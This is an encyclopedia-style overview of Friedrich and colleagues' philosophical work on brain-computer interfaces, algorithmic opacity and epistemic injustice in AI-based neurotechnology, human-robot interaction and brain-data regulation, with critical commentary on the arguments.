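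*Thoughts Unlocked by Technology* (Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) reports a representative online survey of 1,000 people in Germany, aged 18 to 65, from the summer of 2018. Its 20 items covered knowledge of BCIs and attitudes to the ethical, social and legal questions they raise. Respondents mostly attributed both agency and responsibility to the user, which agrees with Bublitz and colleagues. They were ambivalent about BCIs overall, and most had never used one.

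### Implants that predict words

When Steinert and colleagues wrote their paper, steering a device by BCI was usually slow and error-prone. Implants now let some paralysed people move a cursor or a robotic arm fairly smoothly, often by attempting the movement rather than imagining it. These users have more guidance control, as Steinert and colleagues expected.

In Benjamin Libet's experiments, unconscious activity in the brain's motor areas preceded people's feeling of deciding to move. Steinert and colleagues argue that such activity can't set off a BCI, because a BCI requires a deliberate mental act. They conclude that BCI actions may come closer than ordinary ones to being consciously initiated. This holds only if the unconscious activity can't trigger the decoder, which is less certain with implants. An implant in the motor cortex records from one of the areas where that activity occurs,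 and a decoder built for speed might respond to it.

Speech BCIs raise a problem that the wheelchair doesn't, because choosing words is most of what a speaker is doing, whereas the exact route hardly matters to someone sending a wheelchair to the bathroom. The user tries to say a sentence, a decoder estimates which sounds she is attempting, and in many systems a language model then predicts the most likely words. This is an active BCI, and she has executory control. But if she tries to say "I don't want the operation" and the system leaves out "don't", she hasn't agreed to anything, although her intention to speak caused the sentence. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* warns of such changes in meaning, and adds that in young patients it may be difficult to tell a harmful intention from a decoding error.

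In this case, the user needs control over content as well as over starting, steering and stopping. The simplest way to provide it is to have her confirm each sentence before the device speaks it. Confirming is an action, so the sentence becomes hers even if the language model supplied some of the words, much as people sign letters drafted by others. If the device speaks unless she stops it, she has only veto control over the wording, which isn't enough on Steinert and colleagues' account.

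Speech implants can also make the distinction between active and passive BCIs less clear. Kunz and colleagues found in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) that implants could pick up some of what people said only in their heads, including numbers they were silently counting. They also tested safeguards, including one that keeps the decoder locked until the user thinks of a particular keyword. Without such a safeguard, a device built for deliberate speech could read out private thoughts, and its user would have performed no action in Steinert and colleagues' sense.

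## Algorithms and the interaction between people and machines

Friedrich came to AI through the software inside BCIs. Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018) point out in *Brain–Computer Interfaces* that ethicists had largely neglected this software. They ask how much of the existing ethics of algorithms, which deals with topics such as credit scoring and criminal sentencing, also applies to BCIs. The paper is the last of the seven in Friedrich's habilitation thesis.

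### The software in the interface

Algorithms in a brain-computer interface (BCI) pick out and classify the relevant brain signals, trigger the device's response, and sometimes take over from the user, for example by steering a wheelchair around an obstacle.

Wolkenstein and colleagues take their list of possible problems from a 2016 survey by Mittelstadt and others. On that account, an algorithm produces evidence for acting, and the evidence can be inconclusive because it rests on correlations, inscrutable because nobody can follow how the algorithm reached it, or misguided because the data or the designers were biased. In a BCI, the evidence is a finding that the user has a certain intention or feeling, and the device usually acts on it at once.

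Opacity is a safety problem because a wheelchair user can't tell when the software will misread her. Giving the algorithm more time makes it more accurate, but a chair that reacts late is also dangerous.

A passive BCI also raises a privacy problem. People normally know their own feelings in a way that nobody else does, which philosophers call privileged access. A device might register that a woman is upset during a conversation before she notices it herself, and Wolkenstein and colleagues suggest that the BCI then has the privileged access instead of her. This seems overstated, because the device has only detected a pattern that tends to accompany a mood. Their more practical worry is that readings that constantly contradict what she believes about herself could confuse her self-image and weaken her ability to make her own decisions. In another of their examples, a BCI stops a user's wheelchair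 because it detects that she is uneasy, though she may be uneasy about the meeting she is on her way to. They conclude that users need to settle in advance which mental states the device may act on.

BCIs can discriminate by working poorly for some users, rather than by treating them unfairly as a biased credit algorithm does. Research cited in the paper suggests that negative emotions are harder to detect in older people's brain activity, so a BCI that relies on detecting them would work less well for older users. That would matter if employers began to expect staff to use one. The authors suggest programming the software to allow for age, or requiring whoever introduces the BCI to offer an alternative.

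They think opacity matters less in BCIs than elsewhere because a BCI uses little data compared with a credit-rating system, and its user is usually also the person who bears the consequences. Neither reason holds for every device. Some speech implants now rely on language models trained on huge amounts of other people's text, and a mood monitor may report to a doctor or an employer.

Avoiding machine learning would make BCIs less effective, and explaining each decision afterwards could make users trust the device too much. Wolkenstein and colleagues prefer audits, in which researchers or regulators test how reliably the software works without having to understand it. They also want users to have a right of veto, for example through an emergency stop. When someone acts through a BCI, the algorithm is part of the action, whereas a bank can assess a loan without one. A veto would help the wheelchair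 user, but not someone whose device has already given his doctor information about him.

### Believing the device over the patient

In *How intelligent neurotechnology can be epistemically unjust* (2022), Schleidgen, Friedrich and Wolkenstein argue that the epistemic features of some AI-based neurotechnology can cause epistemic problems, which are likely to lead to epistemic injustice. They support this with four fictitious scenarios. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who introduced the term "epistemic injustice", distinguished two forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads people to give a speaker too little credit. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the concepts for it.

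Suppose a man with bipolar disorder wears a device that estimates his mood from his brain signals and sends the results to his psychiatrist. One week, it reports the start of a manic episode. He says that he is just happy because he has a new job. An injustice could then come about as follows:

1. The software has learned which brain patterns tend to accompany mania, but happiness about a job might produce a similar pattern.
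2. Neither he nor his psychiatrist can see what led to the result. If his sister had said that he was talking too fast, he could have asked her for examples and replied to them.
3. The psychiatrist treats the reading as a measurement and his explanation as an opinion. She may even count his denial as a symptom, since people with mania often deny that they are ill. Nothing he says can then make her believe him.
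4. She raises his medication, and he begins to doubt his own judgement.

This is unjust if she discounts what he says because he is a psychiatric patient, or because machines seem objective to her, without asking how often the device is right. She would wrong him even if he turned out to have been manic. There may also be a hermeneutical problem if the software offers only "depressed", "stable" and "manic", and the clinic gradually stops discussing moods in any other terms.

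However, there is a good case for trusting the device. People in the early stages of mania often don't realise that they are ill, and an early warning could save the man's job or his life. The device measures him in the same way every day, while a psychiatrist may see him once a month. A reading can also make people more credible, as when brain scans reveal awareness in some unresponsive patients who have no other way to show it. The Technical University of Munich's *AI, neurotechnology and society* (2025) reports that Georg Starke and Marcello Ienca, Friedrich's co-author on brain data, also see great promise in combining AI with neurotechnology, for example to predict seizures, but think that developers must earn the public's trust.

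The psychiatrist's trust in the device should depend partly on how rare mania is. Suppose the man is manic on 20 days out of 1,000, and the device detects 90% of those days but gives a false alarm on 5% of the others. It will give 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms will be right. That is enough to justify a phone call, but hardly a higher dose. She should also ask what the device's accuracy was measured against. If its makers tested it against patients' own reports, the results don't show that it is right when it disagrees with a patient. It would be better evidence if patients who rejected its warnings often ended up in hospital.

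In *Healthy Mistrust* (2024), Friedrich's co-author Wolkenstein examines an extreme form of trust. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the paper considers the thesis that a medical algorithm's result must completely replace a patient's other beliefs on the matter. Given the error rates above, that would be a mistake. *Why Won’t You Listen To Me?* (2023) discusses devices that predict events such as epileptic seizures and advise the user what to do, and warns that their predictions could replace the user's own choices.

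*Participant Engagement, Epistemic Injustice, and Early-Phase Implanted Neural Device Research* argues that patients who test implants still in development should be key contributors of knowledge, and that researchers wrong them by asking for their insights and then not using them.

These questions arise naturally in psychiatry because its diagnoses depend so much on what patients say. Friedrich, Seifert and Schleidgen published an article on AI-based self-tracking of the mind in 2021 and a chapter on AI-based interventions in psychiatry and psychotherapy in 2023.

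### What "interaction" means

A further question is whether the man interacts with his device at all or is merely monitored by it. Friedrich's research group in Hagen worked on such questions. FernUniversität in Hagen's *Human-Machine Interaction* explains that technology is challenging the traditional relationship between doctor and patient, and patients may become increasingly intimate with some devices, or even fuse with them.

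In *On Humans and Machines* (2022), Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen question how well three older ideas about people and technology describe current neurotechnology. These ideas are humans as toolmakers, humans as "deficient beings" who use technology to make up for their natural weaknesses, and the cyborg, which is part human and part machine.

The group's 2023 article with Gerlek and Assadi looks at the word "interaction" itself. The authors start from its dictionary meaning, mutual action or influence, and ask four questions about its use in each discipline: who interacts, how, for what purpose and in what context. Some of their findings are as follows:

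| Discipline | Who interacts? | How? | For what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, 1950s to 1980s | A user and a computer, in unequal roles | By exchanging data | To solve the user's problems |
| Computer science since the late 1980s | People and machines, in more equal roles | Through communication and dialogue | To find and solve problems and change surroundings |
| Game theory | Rational decision-makers | By adopting strategies | To maximise their rewards |
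| Sociology | For a long time only humans, now machines too in some theories | By adapting to or interpreting each other | To build and maintain social structures |
| Psychology | People, but also behaviours, systems and machines | Through continuous mutual adaptation | Among people, mainly to form relationships |

Some philosophers object to the word "interaction". Karen Barad prefers "intra-action", because "interaction" suggests that the two sides exist independently before they meet. The authors also distinguish between interaction, a machine's capacity for it, and a machine's tendency to draw people in. A chatbot has the capacity even when nobody uses it, and if people can't stop using it, it also has a strong tendency to draw them in.

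They conclude that a single correct definition of interaction seems impossible, and that people debating the ethics of machines should make clear which meaning they intend. If the device adapts to the brain signals of the man with bipolar disorder and he changes his behaviour in response to its warnings, they interact in the sense of mutual influence, but not on theories that require both sides to understand each other's intentions.

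### Whether a robot can be a partner

Social robots, designed to communicate with people, are a harder case because they imitate human behaviour. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen argue in *Imitating the Human* (2022) that this imitation may change how people understand social interaction. They compare the technical operations that produce the imitation with concepts such as emotionality.

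In *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics*, Schleidgen and Friedrich (2022) ask whether people and robots can act jointly. They start from a common definition of joint action, in which two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in their environment. Most researchers agree that joint action among humans requires mutual understanding, meaning that each side understands enough of the other's intentions, feelings or reasons to predict what the other will do.

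Schleidgen and Friedrich argue that when people feel they understand a robot, as they often do, they are projecting their own attitudes onto it. The relation goes only one way, and believing that a robot understands you doesn't mean that it does. People readily attribute knowledge, attitudes and emotions to machines with humanlike faces or voices, and designers use this tendency to encourage cooperation.

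Schleidgen and Friedrich examine several theories of understanding to find out whether robots can understand people. In the cybernetic tradition, which goes back to Claude Shannon and others, communication succeeds when the receiver reproduces a message accurately. Robots can do that, but Schleidgen and Friedrich consider the theory too thin because it leaves out what messages mean. Other theories are more demanding. "Theory-theory" holds that people understand others by applying an implicit theory of how minds work, while simulation theory holds that they imagine themselves in the other person's place. Shaun Gallagher thinks that people can often perceive emotions and intentions directly in someone's words, movements and expressions, as part of physically interacting with that person. Schleidgen and Friedrich doubt that robots can meet any of these more demanding standards. They conclude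 that, for now, it isn't legitimate to speak of joint interaction between humans and robots in the same sense as between humans.

Several philosophers disagree. Anna Strasser, quoted in Schmidt and Loidolt's *Interacting with Machines* (2023), would accept an artificial agent as a social partner if it uses socio-cognitive abilities to contribute to a reciprocal exchange of social information. In *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), Brinck and Balkenius also treat the robot as a partner rather than a tool in mutually adaptive interaction, as long as it responds to similar cues and patterns of behaviour as humans do. Johanna Seibt thinks philosophers need new concepts for social interactions in which one side lacks the usual human capacities. She uses the term "sociomorphisation". According to Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be* (2024), this means that people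 treat AI systems as able to cooperate without necessarily thinking of them as human.

A robot and a man might carry a table down a flight of stairs together. The robot matches his pace, stops when he stumbles and tilts its end when he looks at the low ceiling. He also adjusts to the robot, and the table arrives undamaged. They have coordinated their actions to change something in their environment, which is all the definition of joint action requires. Schleidgen and Friedrich say understanding matters because it makes the other side predictable, and they acknowledge that predicting people statistically seems to work well in many contexts. If the robot predicts the man well enough to carry the table with him, it is hard to see what else this task requires.

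They reject weaker notions of joint interaction mainly on moral grounds. Calling a robot a social agent suggests that it has responsibilities, and people would then have to either lower their moral standards to suit robots or apply a double standard. The concern is reasonable, because the manufacturer shouldn't be able to blame the robot if the table falls on someone.

But a more precise vocabulary could prevent this. Schmidt and Loidolt call it "collaboration" when a person and a machine share a goal that the person has set, and people have fully anticipated and programmed what the machine may do. It is "cooperation" if people haven't fully done so. Both are weak forms of partnership. Schmidt and Loidolt reserve "social partnership" in the strong sense for beings that are broadly equal, and argue that even full autonomy wouldn't be enough to qualify a machine. By these definitions, the robot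 with the table is cooperating, which doesn't imply that it is responsible for anything. Frijns, Schürer and Koeszegi (2023) also build the inequality between people and machines into their model of joint action, to help designers prevent communication failures.

Schleidgen and Friedrich also conclude that it isn't ethically justified to treat robots as moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. This doesn't follow from their argument. Newborn babies and most of the unresponsive patients Friedrich has written about can't take part in joint action in the paper's demanding sense, but they are still moral patients. Whether a robot is a moral patient presumably depends on whether anything can be good or bad for it, which the paper doesn't examine.

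The paper appeared in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT, and its examples are robots such as Pepper and Paro, a robot seal for elderly people. Today's language models can discuss what a person probably believes or wants, so a robot equipped with one would come closer to the mindreading that some of these theories require. But Schleidgen and Friedrich would still ask whether the robot understands the person or only predicts what she will do.

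### Rules for brain data

Friedrich's clearest contribution to regulation is the 2022 framework for brain data that she proposed with Ienca and others. It covers four areas: binding law, ethical guidelines and other soft law, responsible innovation, and human rights. It aims to let science and medicine benefit from brain data while preventing harmful uses. *Towards an understanding of global brain data governance* cites the framework in a similar list that also includes participatory governance.

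*The ethical and legal landscape of brain data governance*, published later the same year, describes the lack of a clear framework as a particular problem for researchers who share data across borders. In 2024, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

Whether brain data need their own rules is disputed. According to *A comparative review on neuroethical issues in neuroscientific and neuroethical journals*, several neuroethicists call for stricter protection because they consider such data exceptional. But a phone might detect a bipolar man's mania from his typing and sleep, without measuring his brain, and his employer could misuse that information just as easily. California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information.

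### Work since 2024

In 2024, Friedrich, Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs and Birgit Beck published *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, a volume on the ethics of applied situated cognition, according to the FernUniversität in Hagen. Situated cognition is the idea that thinking depends on people's bodies, tools and surroundings as well as their brains. If a device is part of how someone thinks, removing or altering it may be more like injuring that person than damaging their property.

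Friedrich's published work on AI is mostly about particular uses, such as brain-computer interfaces, psychiatry and social robots. Her department's publication list, which runs to 2023, has no titles about advanced AI as such or the risk of losing control of it.

Her department at the FernUniversität in Hagen addressed language models in its 2024 lecture series. The opening evening in April, with the philosopher Eugenia Stamboliev and the journalist Sylvester Tremmel, was about who is speaking when ChatGPT produces a text and who is responsible for its content. The department planned an evening on AI and authorship in science for October.
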